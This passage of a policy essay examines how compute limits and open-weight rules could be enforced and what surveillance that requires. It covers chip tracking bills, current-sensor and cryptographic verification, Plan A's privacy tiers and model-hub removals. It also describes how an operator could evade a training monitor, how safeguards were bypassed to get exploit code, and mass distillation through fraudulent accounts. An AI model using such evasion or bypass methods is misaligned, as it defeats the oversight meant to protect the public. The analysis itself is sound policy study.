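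A lower limit on training therefore requires a more thorough search. MIRI's researchers accept two years of searching for clusters as small as 16 chips because they think nobody knows how large a training run has to be to be dangerous. Plan A can stop searching earlier because it assumes that a small secret project will stay behind. Its weakness is that it has to work for a decade. Astral Codex Ten expects chips and training methods to keep improving, and warns that once academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, neither country will be able to trust the other's declarations. The 98.5 percent figure should be much less reassuring to someone who expects that to happen in five years.

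### The rules that exist

The American rules closest to these designs apply to chips, not training. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, on conditions that include customer checks and independent third-party testing. These identify the buyer and confirm how powerful the chip is, but they don't show where the chip is a year later. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licenses, so the conditions have not been used much.

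Congress may soon add three laws covering successive steps in the supply chain. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are after they leave the United States. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on November 10 that Congress might include all three in the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to this on December 3. Faisal reported the next day that no other lawmaker had to approve attaching them and that the text was due within days. Congress still has to pass the bill, but it has passed an annual defense bill every year for more than half a century.

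The Chip Security Act comes closest to the chip tracking in the MIRI draft and Plan A. As introduced in May 2025, it defined the products it covered by their export-control classification, which depends mainly on performance. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it doesn't cover a chip that someone buys and keeps in the United States. The Commerce Department would choose how to verify a chip's location, and inspections, company statements or signals from the chip could each be enough.

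These methods differ in cost and in what they reveal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes on-site inspections as effective but too expensive to be routine. An inspector could instead direct a video tour, but the owner could stage it or generate it with AI. The cheapest method for constant use may be to measure how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. A signal in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies over fiber within ten milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without faking the chip's identity. This method shows the enforcer roughly where the chip is, but not what it is being used for.

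The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him they could of course track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer questions about the conversation.

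Nvidia's later actions support Foster. On November 30 it announced that AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips, which can also track them for government audits. The requirement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it does not show that tracking would still work if a smuggler tampered with the chip. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to resist a determined state.

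Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that it calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise ones, so owners could move or hide chips before the inspector arrives. The committee also extended the deadline for basic verification from 180 days to a year, and stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill passes. The bill allows but does not require a central record of each exported chip's location and user, which a later treaty would need.

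Even a perfect location check would miss a Chinese company that rents chips in another country, because the chips never move. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) notes that the AI Overwatch Act includes a provision on such remote access and that the Commerce Department issued its own rule on it in November. To enforce a rule against renting, the government has to know who a data center's customers are as well as where its chips are.

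The Chip Security Act would only let the government locate exported chips. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and the license would be checked before the chip could connect. This system could also let the government decide who may use a chip.

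## Can monitoring a few data centers still expose everyone who uses AI?

Requiring a license to operate a chip would let a government stop people from computing. A government may also want to see what they compute, and it can use the same data center for both purposes. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied networks in which most traffic runs through a few hubs, and distinguished two advantages that a state gains from authority over those hubs. The state can cut an adversary off from the network (the chokepoint effect), and it can collect information about what passes through the hubs (the panopticon effect, named after a prison design in which one guard could see every cell).

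A state may have one of these powers without the other. In financial messaging, the system banks use to arrange transfers with each other, the United States and its allies could demand information from the hub and exclude other countries, as long as they agreed to do so. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand another country's removal from the network. For either power, a state with a hub on its territory also needs institutions that can compel the company running the hub to cooperate.

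Monitoring data centers is a serious problem for the claim that enforcement at a few points needs little surveillance, because everything a chatbot's users type passes through a data center. Inspectors at a chip factory, by contrast, learn almost nothing about the public.

A government that only wants to limit training may still have reason to look at what users do. A capable model can do AI research for anyone who pays, so a secret project could get its research done by a model running in a legal data center. Inspectors who worry about this have to look at inference as well as training.

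### Plan A's privacy terms

In July 2026 a critic of Plan A posted *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* on the online forum LessWrong. As the critic reads the plan, governments could tap the optical cables in the licensed data centers and read nearly all inference as plain text. The AI Futures Project expects most of the economy to depend on AI, in which case those cables would carry companies' product designs and politicians' campaign strategies. The critic compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

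Plan A offers some protection through zero data retention, a provider's commitment not to store users' requests or the model's answers. The critic reports three worldwide caps on inference, depending on how private the inference is. The last column below shows each cap divided equally among 8 billion people.

| Privacy terms | Cap (H100-equivalents) | H100 time per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 | about 1 second |
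| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | about 18 minutes |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion | about 300 hours |

These are the critic's figures, but the Plan A author who replied did not dispute them. "Probabilistic" presumably means the provider would keep a random sample of requests. If all three caps were full, the strongest privacy terms would cover about a millionth of the computing, and 99.9 percent would have no form of zero data retention. The critic adds that only comparatively weak models could run on the private terms.

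One second of H100 time a day would be enough for a person who occasionally asks a chatbot about a medical symptom, but not nearly enough for someone whose AI assistant works through their email and accounts all day. At 30 percent of its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 does about 6×10¹⁴ operations in a second. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 2×10¹¹ operations for each token (a word or part of a word), so one second would produce about 3,000 tokens, or some 2,000 words. The middle tier is much larger, at about six times all the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. The caps look tight mainly because Plan A expects people to use far more AI than they do now.

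One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work without the ban on new open-weight models, and with a much larger share of inference under zero data retention. Dropping the ban carries a risk. Another commenter warned that terrorists would use open-weight models to engineer pandemics, and the reply was that this probably would happen eventually, but that better defenses might prevent the worst outcomes. The author's willingness to allow more zero-retention inference suggests that the private tiers could be much larger without undermining the deal, so the caps the critic reports are not essential to it.

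The author also argues that, among the alternatives, only Plan S, a full shutdown of frontier development, could plausibly carry a smaller risk of surveillance. If the AI race continues without a deal, the author expects that fewer companies and countries will have the best models and that the public will know less about how companies train them. Corporations and governments could then abuse AI more easily.

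The critic's main worry is that governments could drop the privacy terms and keep the monitoring. Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop the United States or China from leaving the deal, but nothing comparable to make either of them respect zero data retention. Another commenter argued that any plan that avoids concentrating power has this problem, because the governments carrying it out could choose an otherwise identical plan that leaves them with more power. If China is willing to sign Plan A, it would presumably prefer a version without the privacy terms.

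The author answered that any plan could turn authoritarian, and that Plan A at least gives the public more insight into AI. That is true, but each country still has a strong reason to check whether the other is secretly training a dangerous model, and little reason to check whether the other reads its own citizens' conversations. Once the taps are installed, a government only has to change a policy to read more.

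Some countries might have better incentives to protect privacy. One commenter expected European governments to use European AI services for state secrets and to audit one another's data centers for spying. Companies with equally good models might also compete on privacy. The critic doubted that governments would extend such protection to foreign customers, and expected start-ups to do more than governments to protect users.

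### Checking the work without reading it

An inspector who learns only how much computing takes place, or what type, threatens users much less than one who can read their messages. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the electric current flowing into a GPU is enough to reveal forbidden training. Kimpson used a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that fits around a cable, to record 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, training or answering requests. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the permitted work alone, so the monitor needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. When the GPU alternated between forbidden training and answering requests, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training, with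 a median delay of three seconds.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a low rate for one GPU, but in a data center with 100,000 GPUs and a coil on each, it would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them, since a large training run would set off thousands of coils together. They would still need a way to investigate the rest, and might want to see what the chips were doing. The monitor can also miss later training if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like.

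Some rules also require information that a current sensor can't provide. The United Nations brief lists the origin of training data and compliance with safety evaluations among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on how rival states could check each other's data centers, argues that totals, such as the number of training operations or the split between training and inference, are too coarse to catch a government secretly developing AI. It recommends giving inspectors evidence about individual jobs instead, preferably their inputs and outputs. Those would include chatbot users' messages.

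The draft proposes a way to check this material without showing it to the inspectors. Taps on the data center's network capture the traffic, but the inspectors receive only hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. A hash does not reveal the data, but it will no longer match if someone alters the data later. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into a sealed computer system inside the data center. That system examines the data and releases only an answer in a format both sides have agreed on.

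Random checks can be sparse and still work. Suppose the system examines one job in every 1,000. An operator who runs 5,000 forbidden jobs would escape detection with probability

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1 percent. The same sampling rate would also reach ordinary people. Someone who sends a chatbot 20 messages a day sends 7,300 a year, and about seven of them would go through the sealed system. No inspector would read them if the system worked as intended.

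However, the system mainly protects users from the other country's inspectors. An American's messages would stay hidden from Chinese officials, but the American operator would have to store the traffic, or be able to reproduce it exactly, for as long as the inspectors might ask about it. Storing it would break a promise of zero data retention. The draft also proposes making the checks programmable, so that inspectors can re-examine old records with better software, which would help them catch tricks that nobody had thought of at the time. But the American government could order the operator to search the same records for something unrelated to AI safety.

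Dean and Larsen propose a log of an AI company's computing that would keep less. It would include transcripts of customers' conversations except where zero data retention applies. For those private requests, it would still record the account key, the model, the time and the number of tokens. Anyone with access to the log could see that an account had used a powerful model heavily at three in the morning, but would not know why.

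Cryptography may eventually make the stored text unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the private data it used. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) described such proofs as infeasible for large models because they add so much computation. It proposed an alternative that needs less computation, building verification on methods that already keep inference private. By November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) had reported advances on zkSNARKs, a compact form of zero-knowledge proof. Anthropic's system, FlashProve, lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that the proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

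A proof about one response provides no information about chips the operator left out of the declaration. Inspectors would still have to find those chips, perhaps with current sensors. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) similarly argues that the broader strategy of confirming that data centers run only permitted models also needs some way to account for undeclared work.

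Lui notes that Plan A recommends starting with inference-only checks and verifying training later. Verifying training is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue under agreed limits. The order also matters for privacy, because inference-only checks examine ordinary users' traffic to confirm that nobody is training, while checks on training mostly examine developers' code and data.

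### What AI companies already see

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that chatbot users already live with the surveillance that Plan A's critics fear. He cites a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, in which eight people died. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence. According to the account Alexander quotes, about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, and some saw signs of a real attack. OpenAI's leaders decided not to because the posts did not meet their threshold for a credible or imminent plan to cause serious physical harm. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI executives to discuss when the company should go to the police.

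The case shows that employees at an AI company can read users' conversations and consider reporting those users. It does not support Alexander's stronger suggestion that companies report people who say "anything wrong", since OpenAI chose not to report even this user. Reports may become more common, because a company that has faced public anger over one missed warning has good reason to lower its threshold for reporting.

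Alexander also claims that only Plan A could end this monitoring, because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI. If the critic's caps are right, the full guarantee would cover very little use. People can also get privacy by running an open-weight model on their own hardware, and the LessWrong critic mentions Tinfoil, a company that sells access to models on terms meant to maximize privacy. Plan A's ban would gradually make these options less useful, because people who relied on open-weight models would be stuck with old ones.

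Other commenters on LessWrong disagreed about how much the government's position would change. One pointed out that American authorities can already, in theory, monitor conversations with commercial chatbots and with open-weight models on rented servers. On this view, Plan A would reduce privacy mainly by depriving people of new models to run at home, which few people do. Another replied that the government now has to ask a company for its records and give a reason. Even if it lied about the reason, it would have to lie to someone outside the government. A direct tap would remove that obstacle, which seems to matter more than how many people run their own models.

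The critic thinks private models can protect people who never use them, as strong encryption does. If enough people use private AI, the authorities can't treat its use as suspicious in itself, and everyone else can switch to it if they start to feel watched. But the critic also thinks locally run models have a "pretty low" chance of staying available throughout a period of very rapid AI progress, even without Plan A. Both sides therefore consider this loss likely, and much of their dispute is over whether to accept it.

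Alexander also compares chip rules with banking to show how mild the rules are. Banks know where their customers buy a sandwich and will alert the government if the seller is Iranian. The comparison works for rules that only require chipmakers to identify their customers. It is less reassuring about inference, because a government can learn about nearly everyone's purchases through a small group of regulated banks. Farrell and Newman describe this as the panopticon effect.

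### Power without surveillance

Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof would not stop a government from switching off the chips. Under Plan A, data center chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time, without knowing anything about individual users. Each country could shut down the other's AI but would expect the same in return, a standoff the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

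If almost all AI computing is in a few licensed buildings, inspectors can leave everyone else alone, but whoever controls those buildings has power over everyone who depends on AI. Spreading the chips among millions of owners would weaken that power but make the rules much harder to enforce.

The LessWrong critic objects that Plan A does not specify how the two governments would settle disputes before using this power. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI learn on the job, American regulators want to ban the technique, and the two presidents end up bargaining and threatening each other. In general, a training practice becomes illegal if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal.

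A country might also order a shutdown for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. The critic imagines that China comes to depend less on AI chips than the United States does, and halts everyone's chips to gain an advantage. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because radar can show that missiles are in the air, while experts could easily disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous. A country that expected such disputes might refuse to sign, or might secretly keep some chips outside the system.

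Countries that make neither chips nor leading models have the least protection. Kaltheuner discusses Europe 2031, a scenario in which Europe depends on others for chips, computing and the best AI models. Europe's only leverage is ASML, and it loses control of the company. It can't fall back on new open-weight models because Washington and Beijing have banned them. Other governments can then coerce Europe by threatening to cut off its access. The scenario's solution is for Europe to build data centers for inference on a wartime scale and make itself indispensable to others.

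Plan A also addresses the risk of concentrated power. The AI Futures Project expects that, without a deal, a tiny group or even one person could end up controlling the only superintelligent AIs, meaning AIs far smarter than humans. The plan would make AI research public so that dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders. According to Alexander, Plan A predicts that about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power by 2035. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, write that each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify what they were doing, with no single global regulator.

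These measures would spread the ability to build AI more widely than the power to stop it. Ten companies could compete fiercely and still all depend on chips that Washington or Beijing could shut down. Alexander is also less confident than the plan's proponents that governments would adopt all of it. A less idealistic government might ban open-weight models without imposing the duty to publish research that was supposed to make up for the ban.

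On LessWrong, a defender of Plan A answered that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that control by several governments, including some democracies, is much better than control by one dictator. This is a good reason to choose Plan A for someone who expects the AI race to end in dictatorship. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology with many competing suppliers has less reason to choose it, because it would give two governments an off switch that neither has today.

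## How far can developers and model hubs limit the spread of weights?

An off switch in a data center stops the chips in that building. It does nothing to a copy of the model on somebody else's computer, and the copies are small. A model with 120 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up

120×10⁹ × 4 ÷ 8 = 60×10⁹ bytes,

or 60 gigabytes. That fits on a memory stick, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in eight minutes. The new copy works exactly as well as the original, and the sender still has theirs. A smuggler who wants a second chip has to find another chip.

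*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) contrasts weights with quantum computers, which need special refrigerators and shielding that a government can trace. Weights cost almost nothing to copy, and people all over the world already have them. Stout uses this contrast to argue against controls on open-weight models, but the physical facts are not in dispute. Microsoft (2026), in a letter that also opposes prohibition, concedes that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

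People use the phrase "banning open weights" for three different rules. A release ban forbids developers to publish new weights, so it applies to the few organizations that can train a model worth publishing. A hub duty requires sites such as Hugging Face to remove certain models, or to gate them by making users apply before they download. A possession ban forbids anyone to keep or share a copy, so it applies to everyone with a computer. Only a possession ban would call for the police to search laptops, so Plan A's ban on open-weight models would not necessarily require such searches.

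### Stopping new releases

Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models after 2030 is a release ban, because people could keep the copies they had. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom but suspects it may be a small one. The latest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train. If the models of 2030 cost $10 billion, few companies will want to give them away, even if the law allows it. Most open-weight models are Chinese, Alexander adds, so he thinks an American ban on offering them to customers would achieve little, while a Chinese ban on producing them would work.

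The argument from cost applies only to the most expensive models. At the early 2024 prices that Sastry and colleagues used, 10²⁶ FLOP of rented computing cost at least $100 million, so a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, at about 3×10²⁴, would cost around $3 million. A university consortium or a rich enthusiast could pay that and publish the weights. Under Plan A, almost all AI chips would be in licensed data centers, so inspectors would see the training and could catch them. Without inspections, a release ban would mainly restrain companies with reputations and assets to lose. Those companies make the best models, so even this weaker ban would have some effect.

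A developer that keeps its weights private must also prevent their theft. Astral Codex Ten describes the later years of Plan A, when guards would search everyone entering or leaving a data center for USB drives, and the outgoing connection would be so slow that stealing the weights over the network would take decades. Such a slow connection would be very hard to arrange for a small model. For a 60-gigabyte file to take 20 years to send, the data center could send out no more than about 760 bits a second, or roughly 95 letters, which is about as fast as a chatbot writes a single answer. The best models are much bigger and so allow a faster connection. But a data center that serves the public sends out an enormous amount of text, and its guards would need some way to tell an answer from a piece of the file.

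Competitors can also copy much of what a model does without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Six days later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled it from Anthropic's Claude Fable on an industrial scale. Stout, who recounts the accusation, also cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

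That works out at about 670 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic ordinary user might reach in a few months. A company therefore has to compare accounts to spot the copying. Stout thinks companies are well placed to do this because they see how customers sign up, how they pay and what patterns their questions form. He thinks governments should focus on this kind of access and leave published models alone. But this also means that keeping weights closed requires some monitoring of users, most of whom are doing nothing wrong.

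The technology industry mostly opposes release bans. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models in July 2026, and Google and OpenAI joined them over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, but it also opposes blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). These positions are partly commercial, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

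Microsoft's main argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so the people defending computer systems need models of similar ability. It adds that many teams working with open models will find and fix more flaws, and that closed models also have risks, since someone may break into them or they may fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. This reasoning is most convincing for software, where a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, which exploit weaknesses in the human body that defenders can't patch.

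*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a position between the two camps, which it calls selective openness, but accepts that developers can't recall a model after release. Any decision about safety therefore has to come before release, and at present developers make it alone. According to the think tank CFG, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, in which staff trained the model to do malicious tasks. They concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models, and OpenAI released it. Users have since published hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed.

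OpenAI's test was sensible because it covered the model a malicious user could make as well as the one OpenAI meant to publish. A government could require the same test and would have to supervise only a few developers. The comparison with existing models is a weaker safeguard. If every developer may release something slightly more capable than what is already public, each release raises the baseline for the next, and the public can end up with a dangerous model without any single release looking like a big step.

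### Withdrawing a hosted model

The American government showed in June 2026 how fast it can get a model withdrawn when the weights have stayed with the developer. On June 9 Anthropic had released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyberdefense. On the afternoon of June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

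The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. By wording their requests in a certain way, they had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays this down and says that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including several weaker Claude models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order removed one company's product without removing the ability that worried the government. But Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global.

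The restriction lasted less than three weeks. A June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than before.

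Enforcement was very easy in this case. After the government wrote to a single company, Anthropic, a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people went offline, and it later returned with a fix that applied to every user at once. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, nobody could have collected the copies on June 12 or added a classifier to them on July 1.

The order needed little surveillance partly because Anthropic carried it out crudely, shutting out Americans as well as the foreigners Commerce wanted to exclude. Excluding only foreigners would have required asking every user for proof of nationality and collecting hundreds of millions of identity documents. Hosting also involves some observation in normal times. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customers' data for Fable so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it admits that this has hurt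 its goodwill with customers. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home avoids both the recall and the data retention.

It is also uncertain whether the government had the power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order novel because it treats access to a model over the internet as an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud was not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had that authority in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued.

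Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* distinguishes using a model from receiving its weights. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights. Giving a foreigner the weights would probably be a release of technology, which the export regulations cover. But the regulations make an exception for software already in wide circulation, and Stout notes that they generally don't reach freely published software. The government's legal position is therefore strongest while the weights are secret and largely disappears once anyone can download them.

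### What model hubs can remove

A hub can still act after a developer has released a model, but only against the copy on its own site. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, examined how hubs decide what to take down. In one of their cases, from 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher further trained GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He used the new model to post more than 30,000 messages on the board and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan, where visitors could download it with one click.

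Hugging Face had no content policy that covered Kilcher's model. Its chief executive first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the easiest ways to use it, but the staff eventually blocked all access. One anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool". The objection has some merit, since researchers could use a hateful chatbot to build better filters for hate speech.

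Hugging Face has since written much broader rules. Its 2023 policy, for example, forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and tells staff to consider where a model came from and how people have used it. Gorwa and Veale describe three possible grounds for removal: the developer's intention, actual misuse, and the model's capabilities. Intention is the easiest to judge because uploaders tend to state it in the title or description. Misuse happens on other people's computers, so a hub would have to gather evidence from outside its own site to act on it. Judging by capability could rule out almost any general image model, since one that can draw people can usually draw them in ways the law forbids.

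Hubs can therefore deal much more easily with a model named after a particular actress than with a general model that some people abuse. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai, a hub for image models, and found 33,804 flagged as reproducing a real person's likeness. Most of these are adapters, small files that adjust a larger model, and one person can make one from a set of photographs. A release ban aimed at a few large developers would not cover them.

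For a long time Civitai removed very few models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports, from the company's own figures, that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to make child sexual abuse material and was removing about five to ten models a month. Its policy at the time did not explicitly forbid models of identifiable people who had not consented. Civitai later banned all deepfake content of real people.

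Users responded by saving more than 5,000 of the models and uploading them to Hugging Face, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). The models broke Hugging Face's rules too, but some stayed there for nearly five months despite several requests to take them down. If the earlier survey is a fair guide to how many models Civitai's ban affected, these users saved roughly one in seven. Private collectors may have kept others, so the ban probably destroyed fewer than six in seven, though it did make the surviving models harder to find.

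For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) spent 41 days collecting posts from a 4chan board where people ask for fake sexual images of real people and other users make them. Through the posts and the guides they linked to, the researchers found 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual. Nearly all of these were on a single archive site that preserves models other hubs have taken down. Of the models on that site, 63 percent had disappeared from their original hub at least once, but users could still download them.

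The researchers found models by following links that worked, so their sample could not include models that had vanished for good, and the 63 percent figure is not the share of deleted models that survive. The figure does show that people who want a deleted model can often find one with a link from a stranger. Deletion may well stop casual users, who would never look on 4chan.

The study also suggests that upload is a better time to act. Of the models on the archive site, 99.6 percent had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, so two companies could have refused nearly all of them. Cui and colleagues recommend that hubs concentrate on screening uploads. This would also involve relatively little surveillance, because far fewer people publish models than download them. Strict screening might lead uploaders to go straight to the archive, though they would reach a smaller audience there.

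Screening at that scale is hard. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports more than 29,000 results from searching Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often go with abusive models, such as "undress", "girl" and "realistic". Many of those models may be innocent, since plenty of people want realistic pictures, so the number is more useful as an estimate of how many models a moderator would have to examine. If hubs searched only for obvious words, uploaders could choose different ones. CFG counts thousands of "uncensored" language models on Hugging Face, and their makers could drop that label without changing the files.

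Gating is milder than removal. A hub can require people to give their names and accept a license before downloading a model, much like a know-your-customer rule for a cloud company. The hub then knows who took the model, which may deter some people and help an investigator later. But anyone who downloads the model can pass it on to someone who never accepted the license. Unlike removal, gating also creates a list of everyone interested in a sensitive model, most of whom will be researchers or curious amateurs.

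Hubs have mostly done all this voluntarily. Gorwa and Veale found that the European Union's laws barely addressed them. The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act start at 45 million monthly users, which a hub for developers is unlikely to reach, and the AI Act concentrates on those who make and use AI systems. Regulators can still use general product-safety powers to order a hub to take something down. British law goes further on indecent images of children. Its definition includes data "capable of conversion" into such an image, and Gorwa and Veale think that some image models would fit. Such a rule could apply to the person who has the file as well as to the hub.

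### Where recent measures act

The Biden administration's last major export rule on AI, from January 2025, covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but not published weights. A company would have needed a license to send the closed models' weights to many countries, so the enforcer would have dealt with a handful of developers. Mayer Brown notes that the rule extended export controls to model weights but not to the models themselves. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

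The US government's newer system for examining models before release also concentrates on closed ones. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before its release. Lopez (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Semiconductors, and the New Politics of Technology* that officials were expected to exempt open-weight models. The exemption makes some sense while closed models are the most capable, but it means the government skips early review of the models that, unlike closed ones, it could not withdraw after release.

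Chinese open-weight models have drawn a more hostile response. By July 2026 Washington was considering a ban on them, according to Tom's Hardware, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and trade blacklisting over distillation. Stout doubts that either tool would keep the models out. Blacklisting a company limits what Americans may export to it, but they can still download files it has published. The emergency sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

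In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees made a narrower proposal. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they want to keep Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. The government could enforce this through contracts with companies that already have to account for the software they use, and hobbyists could still use Chinese models.

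China's draft export controls, published in October 2026, are almost the reverse of the Fable order. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would restrict deploying certain models overseas but would not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. China therefore seems to want its companies to keep publishing models. But officials can refuse even a simple license, and if Alexander is right that the future of open weights depends on a few Chinese companies, a stricter licensing policy could effectively ban open-weight releases for much of the world.

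The European Union has acted against a particular use of AI by banning "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The ban started to apply on December 2, 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Such apps need no skill, and Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as six cents an image, so closing them would remove the easiest way to make these pictures. It would do less to stop people who have their own tools. On the 4chan board, Cui and colleagues traced 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model, and 42.4 percent of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family. Some of the makers may have used these models through a website that the ban can reach, but those who ran them on their own computers could continue much as before.

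### One model under four rules

The choice of rule matters even when the model stays the same. Suppose that the 120-billion-weight model took 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, about as much as DeepSeek-V3, and that a government wants to keep its abilities away from the public. An H100 at 30 percent of its peak 8-bit speed does about 1.87×10²² operations in a year, so training the model within a year would take

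3×10²⁴ ÷ 1.87×10²² ≈ 160 chips.

Dividing the world's 16 million H100-equivalents by 160 gives a maximum of 100,000 parties, compared with 600 for a run the size of Grok 4's. The true number is again far lower because ownership is concentrated, but an enforcer would still have to watch many universities and small cloud companies. The 1.5 percent of chips that Plan A allows to escape could support about 1,500 such training runs a year. A limit on training therefore works much better for controlling the largest models than for controlling one like this.

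The table is based on the assumption that a single public copy defeats the release ban. For hub removal and the possession ban, how much leakage a government can tolerate depends on its aim. The last column shows what happens after one party evades the rule.

| Rule | Parties observed | Leakage tolerated | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
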